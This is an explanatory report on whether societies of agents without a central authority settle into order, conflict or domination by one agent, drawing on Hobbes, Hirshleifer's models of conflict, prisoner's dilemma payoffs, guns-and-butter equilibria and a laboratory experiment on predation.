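# Societies of agents without a central authority: their stability and outcomes

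## What it means to interact without a central authority

Political theorists and economists use the word "anarchy" for a condition in which agents deal with one another and no authority above them can enforce rules or agreements. An agent is anything that makes choices and acts on them, such as a person, a gang, a state, an animal, or an AI program that pursues a goal on its own. Political thinkers have long asked whether agents under anarchy settle into a lasting order, fall into conflict, or end up under the control of one of them. Game theorists took up the question in the mid-twentieth century, and AI researchers have done so more recently, as AI agents have begun to deal with one another in large numbers.

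In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1995) defined anarchy as a system whose participants can seize and defend resources "without regulation from above". A book chapter with the same title (Hirshleifer, 2009) gives five examples: states competing for the world's resources, gangs fighting in Chicago under Prohibition, miners opposing claim jumpers in the California gold rush, animals holding territories, and male elephant seals fighting over females. A tribe or nation-state has some form of law internally, but its dealings with other tribes or states remain mostly anarchic.

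### Disorder, norms and decentralisation

Hirshleifer distinguishes anarchy from chaos, although everyday English uses "anarchy" for both. Anarchic relations can form a stable system with regular patterns, such as territories and dominance relationships among animals, but some environments cannot sustain such a system.

Anarchy is the absence of a central authority, meaning an agent or body that can impose rules on all the others and enforce them. Agents without one can still have norms and customs, make promises, earn reputations and punish one another for misconduct. *Anarchy, Order, and the Law*, a law review article on models of order without a ruler, cites field studies of diamond dealers who opt out of the legal system, neighbours who settle disputes without law, and communities that manage shared resources. These are imperfect examples of anarchy, since the diamond dealers and neighbours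 usually live in countries with courts they could use, but they suggest that a rule can hold without an official to enforce it.

A system can be decentralised without being anarchic, because agents can make their own decisions while somebody enforces rules on them. On an online marketplace, for example, each seller sets its own prices, but the platform can remove any seller. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for AI agents. It contrasts an open network, where agents across the internet each serve their own user with no shared protocol or way to resolve disputes, with a platform that specifies how agents interact, penalises manipulation and rules on disputes. It calls only the platform a "society". In the looser and more common sense, a society is any group whose members keep dealing with one another, so the open network can also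 be a society, and an anarchic one. Whether a system is anarchic depends on whether something above the agents can reliably stop or punish those that break the rules, not on how free they look from day to day.

### Amorphy, anarchy, hegemony, singleton

Hirshleifer argued that anarchy is fragile, lasts only under certain conditions on fighting and income, and may otherwise break down into something less structured or something more structured, such as a hierarchy.

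| Condition | What the agents hold | Who can make a rule hold | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amorphy | Nothing lasting; they consume resources on the move | Nobody | Fish in the open sea |
| Anarchy | Resources that each defends for itself | Each agent, alone or with allies | Miners and claim jumpers |
| Hegemony | Their own resources, on terms that the strongest sets | The hegemon, as far as its strength and the others' cooperation reach | The United States and the world economy after 1945 |
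| Singleton | Whatever the top agency lets them hold | One agency at the highest level | A world republic or a world dictatorship |

Hirshleifer distinguishes anarchy from "amorphy", his word for an absence of form. For example, fish in the open sea do not defend territories, because their food moves about too much to be worth guarding. Amorphy is disorderly, but it need not be violent. Under anarchy, by contrast, agents hold resources and therefore have a reason to fight.

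A hegemon is an agent or coalition strong enough to set the terms for the others, which remain separate agents. Strength alone may not keep it in that position. Keohane's *After Hegemony* argues that hegemony depends on "asymmetrical cooperation", which a successful hegemon has to support and maintain. Its example is the international economic regimes that took shape under American leadership after the Second World War. The distinction between hegemony and anarchy is blurred. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz holds that when the number of great powers falls to two or one, states provide for their security differently, but international politics remains a system of self-help. Other scholars think a strong enough hegemon reduces anarchy so much that the word is misleading.

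*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. A singleton need not be a tyranny, and could contain a wide variety of agents with their own goals. A superintelligent machine serving as the highest-level agency might only guarantee security in the background, almost undetected.

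Bostrom uses the term "singleton" more broadly than most readers would expect. It would include a moral code that spread to everyone and enforced itself because its followers favoured one another, provided that it coordinated behaviour across the whole world. Nobody would rule that world, and many writers would call it a well-ordered anarchy. When someone argues that a singleton is likely, part of that likelihood may therefore come from cases like this one.

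In this report, the opposite of a singleton is a multipolar outcome, a lasting situation in which several powerful agents coexist and none controls the others.

### Games without an enforcer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines its subject as the study of how the choices of several agents, each with its own preferences, combine into outcomes that none of them may have intended. Game theorists call a game non-cooperative when the players cannot make binding agreements, a condition close to a formal version of anarchy. The label is unfortunate, since players in such games often do cooperate.

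Suppose two boats meet in a narrow channel, and each can keep right or left. In each cell below, the first number is the first boat's payoff and the second number is the second boat's.

| | Second keeps right | Second keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **First keeps right** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First keeps left** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If two boats approaching each other in a harbour both keep right, neither gains by changing course alone. Their choices form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. Both keeping left is another equilibrium. Neither custom needs police to enforce it, because a boat that breaks the custom puts itself at risk of a collision.

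An equilibrium can still be a poor outcome. Suppose two towns that trade with each other must each choose between an old and a new system of weights. Trade works better if both use the new system, but it fails if their systems differ, so if both use the old one, neither gains by switching alone.

| | Second uses new | Second uses old |
|---|---|---|
| **First uses new** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **First uses old** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

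When both towns use the old system, they are in a Nash equilibrium, because a town that switched alone would see its payoff fall from 1 to 0. But both would be better off if they both switched. This would be a Pareto improvement, which is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The towns could agree to switch without a ruler to enforce the agreement, because once both have switched, neither wants to go back.

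In the prisoner's dilemma, talking is not enough to secure cooperation. For example, two miners with neighbouring claims can each leave the other's claim alone (cooperate) or dig into it at night (defect).

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second miner cooperates, the first gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the second defects, the first gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The first miner therefore gets more by defecting in either case, and the same holds for the second, so both defect and each gets 1, though each would get 3 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. The miners can promise each other to cooperate, but each does better by breaking the promise, whether or not the other keeps it.

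The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these payoffs around 1980 in two tournaments between computer programs. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the second from its surviving code in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. When the game repeats, it also matters that twice 3 is more than 5 plus 0. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 2.5 a round, less than the 3 each would get from steady cooperation.

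According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the RAND Corporation, wanted to know whether real people would learn to play the Nash equilibrium. Early in 1950 they had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row. The players did not settle on constant defection. John Nash replied that a hundred linked rounds are a different game from a single one.

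The same table shows what an authority would add. If a court fines a miner 3 for every defection, defecting against a cooperator yields 2 instead of 5, and defecting against a defector yields −2 instead of 1. Cooperation then yields more than defection in both cases, as it would with any fine above 2. Under anarchy no court exists to collect the fine, so anyone who expects order there has to explain what replaces it.

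An agent's security level, or minmax payoff, is the payoff it can guarantee itself even if all the other agents try to minimize that payoff.

| First miner's move | If the second cooperates | If the second defects | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The miner can guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting, and a hostile neighbour can hold the miner to 1, so the miner's security level is 1. An agent that understands its position will not keep accepting less than its security level, which it can get even if every other agent is hostile. The folk theorem, a result about repeated games, implies that a great many outcomes above this level can last if the agents are patient enough.

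Changing the available moves can raise the payoff an agent can guarantee itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an optional version of the dilemma in which either player can refuse to play, and both then get a payoff between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. If that payoff is 2, each miner can secure 2 by leaving. Mutual defection is then no longer an equilibrium, because either miner would do better to leave. Where agents cannot leave and others can combine to rob or destroy them, the payoff they can guarantee themselves may be very low.

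### Three meanings of "stable"

Much of the disagreement about anarchy comes from people using "stable" to mean different things. Game theorists usually mean a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Engineers and biologists are more likely to mean dynamic stability, in which a system returns to its former state after a small disturbance. In debates about world order, the word often means that the number of independent agents does not shrink towards one.

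A society can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose a hundred boats meet at random in a channel, and fifty always keep right while fifty always keep left. Either habit works in about half of all meetings, so no boat has a reason to change, and the mixture is an equilibrium. If a few boats then switch to the right for no reason, keeping right becomes slightly better, and its advantage grows as more boats adopt it, until every boat keeps right. The mixture was stable in the game theorist's sense, because no boat had a reason to change, but not in the engineer's sense, because a small disturbance was enough to end it. Plurality survived the change, since all hundred boats are still there.

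A singleton is the reverse case. Bostrom suggests that one might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop internal challengers from emerging. Such a world would be more stable than a system of rival states in the sense that it would recover from every disturbance. But it would have no plurality left, so stability in the sense of preserving plurality would not apply to it.

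A society tolerates an outcome, in the sense used here, when the outcome can persist because no agent or coalition has both the power and the incentive to end it. Toleration does not imply approval. If a gang in Prohibition-era Chicago extorts money from shopkeepers, the extortion can persist because the shopkeepers lack the power to end it and the gang lacks the incentive. Together, the two miners have an incentive to stop raiding and could stop at any time, but neither can hold the other to the agreement afterward. A coalition that cannot bind its own members has less power than its size suggests. Anyone who has no moves in the game, such as a bystander in a gang war, cannot affect whether the outcome lasts.

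### Five views

Relations among states with no sovereign above them sometimes resemble Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, where everyone has to fear everyone else, and sometimes John Locke's civil society, where most parties keep their agreements. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, set out to explain this variation. Since both occur without a central authority, its absence alone cannot determine the outcome.

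Followers of Hobbes hold that agents without a central authority end in conflict, because none can rely on the others to show restraint. Others reply that agents who expect to meet again can keep order among themselves through retaliation and reputation instead of legal penalties. Balance-of-power theorists expect less trust than that but less ruin than Hobbes did, because rivals check one another and the system of rivals survives. Others doubt that any such balance lasts and expect one agent or coalition to end up in control. Still others think that competition among many agents does last, but that it forces them to give up whatever they valued in order to keep competing.

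The disagreement is partly about whether unconstrained interaction ever reaches a stable state, how bad that state can be, and whether independent powers survive. Whether a single authority would do better is a separate question. People who agree that anarchy is dangerous can still disagree about it because, as Bostrom points out, a singleton that goes bad ruins the whole civilisation.

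## The view that agents without a common power end in conflict

### Hobbes's argument

The best-known argument that anarchy ends in conflict is in Hobbes's *Leviathan*, published in 1651, when the English Civil War was still recent. Hobbes argued that people would live in a state of war "where there were no common power to fear". His argument does not assume that people are especially wicked.

Hobbes begins by arguing that people are roughly equal. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. This leaves even the strongest person unsafe and gives everyone some hope of getting what they want. When two people want the same thing and cannot both have it, they become enemies. Someone who plants a field or builds on a good site should expect others to band together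 and take it, perhaps along with the owner's liberty or life. The invaders then face the same danger from the next group.

Competition of this kind breeds what Hobbes calls "diffidence", which then meant distrust. He thinks the most reasonable protection is "anticipation", which means mastering other people, by force or trickery, until nobody remains who is strong enough to be a threat. Some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their security requires, so others who would gladly live "at ease within modest bounds" cannot hold out for long by defence alone and have to expand too. His third cause of quarrel, after competition and diffidence, is glory. People want others to value them as highly as they value themselves, and they will fight over a word or a smile that suggests otherwise.

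Hobbes considers people under anarchy to be at war even when they are not fighting, because he defines war as any period in which people are known to be ready to fight and have no assurance of peace. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. The damage comes largely from the uncertainty. Nobody farms, builds or trades by sea if somebody else may take the proceeds, so life is poor as well as dangerous.

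People in this condition have good reasons to want peace, and Hobbes thinks that each should give up the right to take whatever they can if others do the same. But anyone who gives it up alone is left open to attack. Promises don't solve this, because "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word" and people keep their word only because they fear the consequences of breaking it. The two miners in the prisoner's dilemma had the same problem. Hobbes's solution is a power that everyone fears more than they fear one another.

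Hobbes's evidence is mixed. He notes that people lock their doors and chests even where laws and officers protect them. This shows that they distrust some of their neighbours, but a lock is a defence, and his argument requires that defence alone fail. He also cites "many places of America", where he says people have no government beyond small families, but he gives no details. Civil wars are a better example, although the two sides are often fighting over who will be the common power. His strongest example is kings, who keep forts, guns and spies on their frontiers "in the state and posture of gladiators". Yet he concedes that their rivalry does not cause the misery he attributes to individuals under anarchy, because kings protect their subjects' industry. Anarchy among a few large, well-defended agents may therefore be much less harmful than anarchy among many weak ones.

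### Which premises do the work

Distrust alone does not lead to war. The numbers below are the payoffs for someone who would rather live in peace than exploit anybody, and who must decide how to treat a stranger.

| | Stranger keeps the peace | Stranger attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the peace** | 3 | −5 |
| **Attack first** | 2 | 1 |

If everyone has these preferences and expects peace, nobody gains by attacking. But if a fraction q of strangers attack, keeping the peace yields 3 − 8q on average and attacking yields 2 − q. Attacking is better once q exceeds 1/7, so if natural conquerors make up even slightly more than a seventh of a population, every peaceful person has reason to strike first.

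Two of Hobbes's premises account for this result. The first is that some people enjoy conquest, which keeps q above zero. The second is that people are equal enough in power that even a weak stranger can kill, which explains the −5. If an unexpected attack did less harm, so that the −5 became 0, peaceful people would keep the peace as long as fewer than half of all strangers attacked. The desire for glory adds to the number of attackers, but the argument works without it.

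In Hobbes's account, moderate people most want mutual cooperation, while "dominators" most want to exploit others. This mixture matters, but many later treatments left it out. *War or peace?* (2006) criticises them for assuming that everyone under anarchy ranks war, peace and exploitation in the same order. The paper proposes studying how a mixed population changes over time instead of deducing the outcome from a single set of preferences.

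The argument also requires that peaceful people cannot recognise one another. The economist Jason Osborne disputes this, according to Mises Daily's *Can the State Improve a Hobbesian World?*, an essay sympathetic to anarchism. Osborne argues that people can talk before they deal with each other and pick up signs of whether the other will cooperate. Even unreliable signs would reduce predation, because a peaceful person could avoid or prepare for the strangers most likely to attack.

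### Guns and butter

Economists began to model Hobbes's problem in the early 1970s, when Winston Bush, Gordon Tullock, James Buchanan and others held workshops on anarchy. Bush's model implied that people without a state would devote too many resources to predation and leave one another worse off. Buchanan later wrote that the group had been "perhaps too influenced" by pessimistic assumptions about behaviour, as Mises Daily recounts.

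Later models need neither dominators nor panic. In *Anarchy*, Skaperdas (2005) assumes only that agents care about their own consumption and that nobody can enforce a contract to disarm. Each agent divides its resources R between arms ("guns") and goods to consume ("butter"). An agent that puts G into guns produces R − G units of butter. All the butter goes into a common pool, and the agents' guns determine who gets it.

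A contest success function turns the guns of each side into its chance of winning. The most common form for two agents is

p₁ = G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ)

where p₁ is the first agent's chance of winning the whole pot. If the agents do not mind risk, p₁ can equally be the share that the first agent receives when they divide the pot under the threat of a fight. The exponent m is the decisiveness of fighting. If one side has twice as many guns as the other, its chance of winning is 59% when m is 0.5, 67% when m is 1 and 89% when m is 3. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, relate m to luck: the higher it is, the less chance has to do with the result. Skaperdas suggests that m was higher for the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years War than for the feudal levies of medieval Europe.

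An extra unit of guns has two effects on the agent that buys it. It increases the agent's share of the pot, but it also shrinks the pot by one unit, of which the agent would have received the fraction p. At the best choice the two effects are equal:

(increase in share per extra gun) × (size of the pot) = p

When two identical agents each hold G guns, an agent's share of the pot rises at a rate of m/(4G) per additional gun, the pot is 2(R − G) and each agent's share p is ½. Substituting these values gives m(R − G) = G, so in the Nash equilibrium each agent spends the fraction m/(1 + m) of its resources on guns.

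The same steps work for N identical agents who all contest one pot. The increase in share is then m(N − 1)/(N²G), the pot is N(R − G) and p is 1/N. These give m(N − 1)(R − G) = G, and therefore

G/R = m(N − 1) / (1 + m(N − 1))

The table shows the percentage of its resources that each agent spends on guns.

| Decisiveness m | 2 agents | 3 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 33% | 50% | 69% |
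| 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 67% | 82% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 67% | 80% | 89% | 95% |

This spending gives nobody an advantage. Ten equal agents with m = 1 each put 90% of their resources into guns. Each gets a tenth of the pot, the same share as if nobody had armed, but the pot is only a tenth of the size. Spending rises with m because each gun then adds more to its owner's share. It rises with N because a producer keeps only 1/N of what it adds to the pot. This is Hobbes's point that industry has no place where its "fruit" is uncertain. But the steep rise with N depends on everyone being able to take everyone else's output. An agent that could protect part of its butter would have more reason to produce.

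Universal disarmament cannot be an equilibrium in this model, because an agent with a single gun takes everything if nobody else has one. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, showed that this conclusion depends on the formula for success. The formula above uses the ratio of the two sides' guns, which he thought suited fighting on an open battlefield with full information. Where the weaker side has refuges and the victor tires or gets distracted, he preferred a formula based on the difference between the two sides' efforts, under which a side with no guns still keeps something.

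In one of his examples, two sides compete for a prize worth 100. If neither arms, each expects 50. Under the difference formula, a side that spends 50 on guns against an unarmed rival has about an 88% chance of winning, so it expects only 38 after paying for them. It does better to stay unarmed, and peace is an equilibrium. Under the ratio formula with m = 1, each side spends 25 on guns and is left with 25. The conclusion that anarchy must lead to arming therefore depends partly on an assumption about how completely the armed can dispossess the unarmed.

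The model also works when agents start out unequal. If one agent has 120 units of resources, another has 80, and m = 1, Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that each spends 50 on guns, half the average resources. The richer agent then produces 70 units of butter and the poorer one 30, and each expects to get 50. The poorer agent closes the gap because it has less to lose by neglecting production. Hirshleifer called this tendency the paradox of power. It gives some support to Hobbes's premise of equality, since anarchy can produce rough equality of power as well as start from it. The result is fragile, however. Skaperdas notes that resources do bring power when agents dislike risk or when their products complement one another.

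Productivity can even be a disadvantage. If one agent makes twice as much butter per unit of resources as the other, and m is 1, the more productive agent makes fewer guns, because it gives up more butter for each one, and gets only 41% of the pot. Skaperdas connects this with the many conquests of rich, settled states by poorer peoples from Central Asia, and cites work by Francisco Gonzalez on conditions under which a society would turn down a better technology even if it were free. He warns against taking the pattern as a law, because productive societies have often been powerful too.

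### When anarchy breaks down

The equilibrium in the guns-and-butter model is wasteful, but it can last. According to Hirshleifer, it lasts only if decisiveness is low enough that returns to fighting effort diminish strongly, and incomes exceed the minimum that agents need to survive.

The reason for the first condition is easiest to see when agents fight over the resources themselves, such as land, and not just over what they produce. Suppose one side holds twice as much land as the other, and both devote the same fraction of their land to fighting. If the fight divides the land according to the contest success function, the new ratio of their holdings is the old ratio raised to the power m.

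| Round | Ratio of land when m = 0.5 | Ratio of land when m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 |
| After 1 round | 1.41 | 4 |
| After 2 rounds | 1.19 | 16 |
| After 3 rounds | 1.09 | 256 |

If decisiveness is low, the holdings return towards equality after a disturbance, so the system is dynamically stable. But if it is high, a small lead grows until one side has nearly everything, and a hierarchy replaces anarchy. The view that one agent or coalition ends up in control starts from this possibility.

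The second condition can fail even when the agents remain equal. In the model with N agents, each consumes R/(1 + m(N − 1)). If R is 100, m is 1 and an agent needs 30 to survive, three agents can live on 33 each, but four would get only 25 each. With m = 0.5, five agents can survive. Below the minimum, agents die, leave or stop defending resources that are no longer worth the effort. If some die or leave, the others' incomes rise and a smaller anarchy may continue. If everyone stops defending, the result is amorphy.

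The two conditions are connected, because greater decisiveness also raises spending on guns, which reduces incomes. A new weapon could therefore end an anarchic order either by letting one side pull ahead or by raising spending on guns until nobody has enough left to survive.

### Why armed rivals usually settle

In the models described so far, either the winner of a fight takes the whole prize or the rivals divide it in proportion to their strength. Real rivals can choose whether to fight or divide the prize. In Skaperdas's account, they first decide how much to arm, then negotiate, and fight only if they fail to agree. They have several reasons to reach an agreement.

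The simplest reason for two sides to settle rather than fight is that war destroys things. If two equally armed sides contest 100 units and a war would destroy 20, each can expect an average of 40 from fighting. Any division that gives each side more than 40 is better for both. Most people also prefer a certain half to an even chance of all or nothing, which makes settling more attractive still. A war may also leave the goods with people who can make less use of them. If a victor takes land and its inhabitants flee, the victor has too few people to work it, and the loser has too many people for the land that remains.

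Sides that settle still arm, because guns affect the terms of the settlement. Garfinkel and Skaperdas compare several rules for dividing a prize. The table applies their formulas to a prize of 100 when m is 1, a war would destroy 20, and each side pays for its guns separately.

| Outcome | Guns per side | Gross payoff per side | Net payoff per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 20 | 40 on average | 20 |
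| Settlement in proportion to strength | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Settlement that gives each side its expected payoff from war plus half of what peace saves | 20 | 50 | 30 |

When the sides divide the prize in proportion to their strength, they arm more heavily than they would for war, because the prize is larger, but they still do better than by fighting. Under the last rule, guns affect only part of the division, so the sides buy fewer. A custom for resolving disputes can save resources even though nobody enforces it, and Skaperdas concludes that anarchy can have widely different outcomes depending on its norms. By Hobbes's definition, all of these settlements would still be war, since both sides remain ready to fight, but people who can produce and trade are far from the misery he described.

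In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon models two states that choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. In the model, they can cooperate by limiting military competition, but only as far as a "war constraint" allows, so part of the cost of anarchy remains even when they cooperate.

### When rivals fight anyway

Given these reasons to settle, wars need an explanation. The usual one is that the sides misjudge each other or have different information. Skaperdas argues that war can be rational even when both sides know everything about each other, because winning now changes the future balance of power.

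His example has two periods. In each period there are 100 units of butter, and each side has to spend 20 on guns because neither can make a binding promise to disarm. If they settle, each gets half the butter, for a net payoff of 50 − 20 = 30. If they fight, the war destroys 20 units and each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so each side's expected payoff is 40 − 20 = 20. If only the first period counted, both sides would prefer to settle.

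But a war eliminates the loser. In the second period the winner has all 100 units and no longer needs guns, so before the war each side can expect ½ × 100 = 50 from the second period, compared with 30 if they settle. The discount factor δ is the weight that the sides give to the second period.

| | First period | Second period | Total when δ = 0.4 | Total when δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle | 30 | 30δ | 42 | 57 |
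| Fight | 20 | 50δ | 40 | 65 |

Fighting is better when 20 + 50δ exceeds 30 + 30δ, that is, when the discount factor δ is greater than ½. Each side loses 10 from the war's destruction in the first period and gains 20 in the second, which it would otherwise have spent on arms. The cost of staying armed, rather than greed for the other side's share, makes fighting tempting. If arms cost only 10 per side, war would not be worthwhile at any δ below 1. If they cost 20 but the peace had to last indefinitely, war would be attractive at any δ above ⅓, because the winner would save on arms in every later period.

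In Skaperdas's example, patient agents are the ones who fight. This reverses the common intuition, found in the view that agents can keep order through repeated dealings, that patience makes cooperation possible. The results differ because repeated dealings require both sides to survive, while in his example one war removes a rival for good. Skaperdas suggests that the wars of Alexander, Napoleon and Hitler, among others, could fit this pattern, but he offers them as illustrations and does not test the explanation against alternatives.

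The example also depends on having only two sides. A winner who still faces a third power has to stay armed, so it doesn't get the saving on arms that made the war worthwhile. Hobbes saw the same difficulty when he wrote that the invader "again is in the like danger of another". For a patient agent with several rivals, eliminating one may be worth little unless doing so makes it possible to eliminate the rest.

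### A laboratory test

In *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, Duffy and Kim (2003) tested whether real people would reach an anarchic equilibrium, and whether a governing agent would help. They used a related model in which each person is either a producer or a predator. Producers divide their time between making goods and defending them, and predators take a share of the goods. The more time producers spend on defence, the larger the share they keep, but the less they make.

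The subjects were undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of three sessions without a government, ten of them played 30 rounds. In every round each player forecast what the others would do, then chose a role without knowing the others' choices. Players could not communicate. The instructions used neutral terms, such as "Type A" for predators, so that nobody would respond to the idea of stealing. Three other sessions had an eleventh player, "the agent", who announced at the start of each round how much time every producer would spend on defence. The producers had to comply, and the agent earned the same as a producer.

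If all ten players had produced and nobody had spent any time on defence, each would have earned $6.00 a round. But a single predator among nine undefended producers could take $54.00. The predicted equilibrium without a government had seven predators and three producers, with the producers spending 70% of their time on defence. Predators would earn $0.60 a round and producers $0.41. With a government, the agent was predicted to require producers to spend 80% of their time on defence. At that level producing always earns more than preying, so everyone would produce and earn $1.20.

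The table gives averages over the last ten rounds of each session.

| Session | Time producers spent on defence | Predators out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Without government, 1 | 70% | 7.1 |
| Without government, 2 | 29% | 8.5 |
| Without government, 3 | 68% | 6.8 |
| With government, 1 | 79% | 0.4 |
| With government, 2 | 80% | 0.1 |
| With government, 3 | 78% | 1.2 |

Two of the three groups without a government came close to the predicted equilibrium. In the second group, producers defended too little, which encouraged more players to prey on them. In two of its rounds all ten players chose to be predators and nobody produced anything, an outcome that Duffy and Kim identify with Hirshleifer's amorphy. The collapse never lasted, because a lone producer earns a little when everyone else is a predator. In each of the other two groups, one player produced in all of the last ten rounds, but nobody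 in the second group did.

The agents in the government sessions took about ten rounds on average to discover that requiring 80% defence nearly eliminated predation. Each then lowered the requirement to 70% at least once, hoping that everyone would keep producing, but between four and eight players promptly turned to predation. In the last ten rounds, players earned about $1.16 a round with a government and about $0.59 without one.

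This is good evidence that predation can persist among ordinary people who have no authority over them, and that a binding rule on defence can nearly double their earnings. It is weaker evidence that anarchy in general is like this. Only six groups took part, and the rules of the experiment excluded most of what people use to keep order without a ruler. Players could not talk, identify a predator, retaliate against one or form a defensive alliance. The government was also unusually good, since its interests were identical to those of the producers and nobody could disobey or overthrow it. Duffy and Kim point out that they cannot tell whether the government helped by compelling the producers or merely by coordinating them. They propose an experiment in which it would only recommend a level of defence. If recommendations worked as well as the binding rule, much of the benefit would not require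 a central authority.

Earlier experiments support the model's more specific prediction about the technology of conflict. Duffy and Kim report that in a two-player game run by Yvonne Durham, Hirshleifer and Vernon Smith, players produced less when appropriation was more effective. John Carter and Charles Anderton found that predation increased when they made it more effective relative to defence.

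### What the model leaves out

The guns-and-butter model treats each state or group as one agent with purely material aims, which Skaperdas considers its main weakness. He thinks this description may have fit states that kings owned and fought for as private property, but that it fit less well after Napoleon showed that Frenchmen would fight for their country. The model leaves out ideology and legitimacy. It also leaves out glory, Hobbes's third cause of conflict, so it may understate the risk of war between agents who care about status.

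Much also depends on decisiveness, but when Garfinkel and Skaperdas surveyed the field, they knew of no empirical estimates of a contest success function, which would measure it. We can therefore use the model to explain why a change in weapons might increase the losses from anarchy, but not to estimate those losses in any particular case. Their basic version also gives defenders no advantage over attackers, although they show how to add one. A strong enough advantage would remove much of the reason for Hobbes's anticipation.

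The basic model also leaves out the common power that is supposed to solve the problem. The economist Benjamin Powell, whose argument Mises Daily summarises, objects that a government consists of people. If everybody is as selfish as the model assumes, rulers will use their power for themselves, and whether government is better than anarchy will depend on how much they take.

Finally, agents in the basic model choose only once, so they have no history with one another and no reputation, and a raid does not affect how others treat the raider later. Skaperdas's example adds a second period, but a defeated rival is gone by then. The example does not cover the more common case in which both sides survive and the victim can remember the raid.

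## The view that agents can keep order among themselves

Several writers argue that order is possible without a ruler, even if people are no kinder than Hobbes thought. They claim that selfish agents often do best by keeping their agreements, because others will respond if they don't. A miner who robs a neighbour, for example, gains from it once, but the robbery may have consequences for years if the neighbour survives and stays. The political theorist Michael Taylor and Robert Axelrod worked out the argument mathematically, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied villages that had managed without much help from a central authority, and the economists David Friedman and Peter Leeson applied the argument to law and trade.

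### How retaliation can sustain cooperation

Suppose the two miners in the prisoner's dilemma face the same choice every night, with no known last night. Each follows the rule of cooperating until the other defects, and defecting on every night after that. A miner who keeps cooperating gets 3 a night. A miner who defects gets 5 once and then 1 a night. With a discount factor of δ, these two streams of payoffs are worth

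Cooperate: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

Defect: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = ½

A miner who defects gains 2 tonight and loses 2 on every later night. When δ is ½, the later losses are worth 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which adds up to 2, equal to the gain. A miner with a higher δ gives the future more weight and so does better by cooperating.

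The discount factor δ here combines patience with the chance of meeting again. A miner who values tomorrow's payoff at 95% of tonight's is very patient, but if the neighbour has an even chance of moving away tomorrow, δ is only 0.475 and cooperation fails. The argument also fails if the miners know which night is the last. Neither can be punished after that night, so both will defect then whatever happened earlier. That removes the reason to cooperate on the night before, and so on back to the first night.

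Permanent retaliation is harsh, since a single mistake ends cooperation for good. Tit for tat, the program that won both of Axelrod's tournaments, begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. It punishes a single defection only briefly, which makes it a weaker deterrent. A miner can defect once for 5, accept 0 the next night as punishment, and then return to 3. This gains 2 at once and loses 3 a night later, so tit for tat deters it only if δ is at least ⅔.

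In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod found the same pattern in the trenches of the First World War. Where the same units faced each other for weeks, soldiers on both sides often avoided shooting to kill and retaliated when the other side broke the truce. No authority stood above both armies, and the commanders of each opposed these truces and eventually disrupted them by ordering raids. But the calculation doesn't show that cooperation will arise, only that it can last, because constant defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, one of the many bad outcomes that the folk theorem allows.

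### What changes with many agents

In a large group the victim of a cheat may never meet the cheat again, so retaliation has to come from somebody else, who must first find out what happened. Suppose everyone meets a new partner in each round, and each new partner has a chance k of knowing that a cheat has cheated before. Partners who know will defect, leaving the cheat with 1, and the others will cooperate and lose out, giving the cheat 5. Honesty is then at least as profitable as cheating only if

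k × δ ≥ ½

| Chance that a new partner knows | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.63 |
| 60% | 0.83 |
| 50% or less | No discount factor below 1 is enough |

With two miners k is 1, which gives the original condition. When fewer than half of new partners know, even a perfectly patient agent does better by always cheating, because it can always find enough new victims. Gossip, letters of recommendation and customer ratings help to keep order by raising k.

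Even when everyone knows who cheated, someone has to punish the cheater. If ten herders share a pasture and one grazes too many cattle, the other nine can retaliate by doing the same, but this ruins the pasture for everyone. *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy* (Powell and Stringham, 2009) describes how Taylor modelled Hobbesian anarchy as a repeated prisoner's dilemma among many players. Taylor concluded that conditional cooperation can be stable if its long-run benefits outweigh the short-run gain from defecting. But it is fragile, since players who cooperate only if enough others do may all stop after a few defections.

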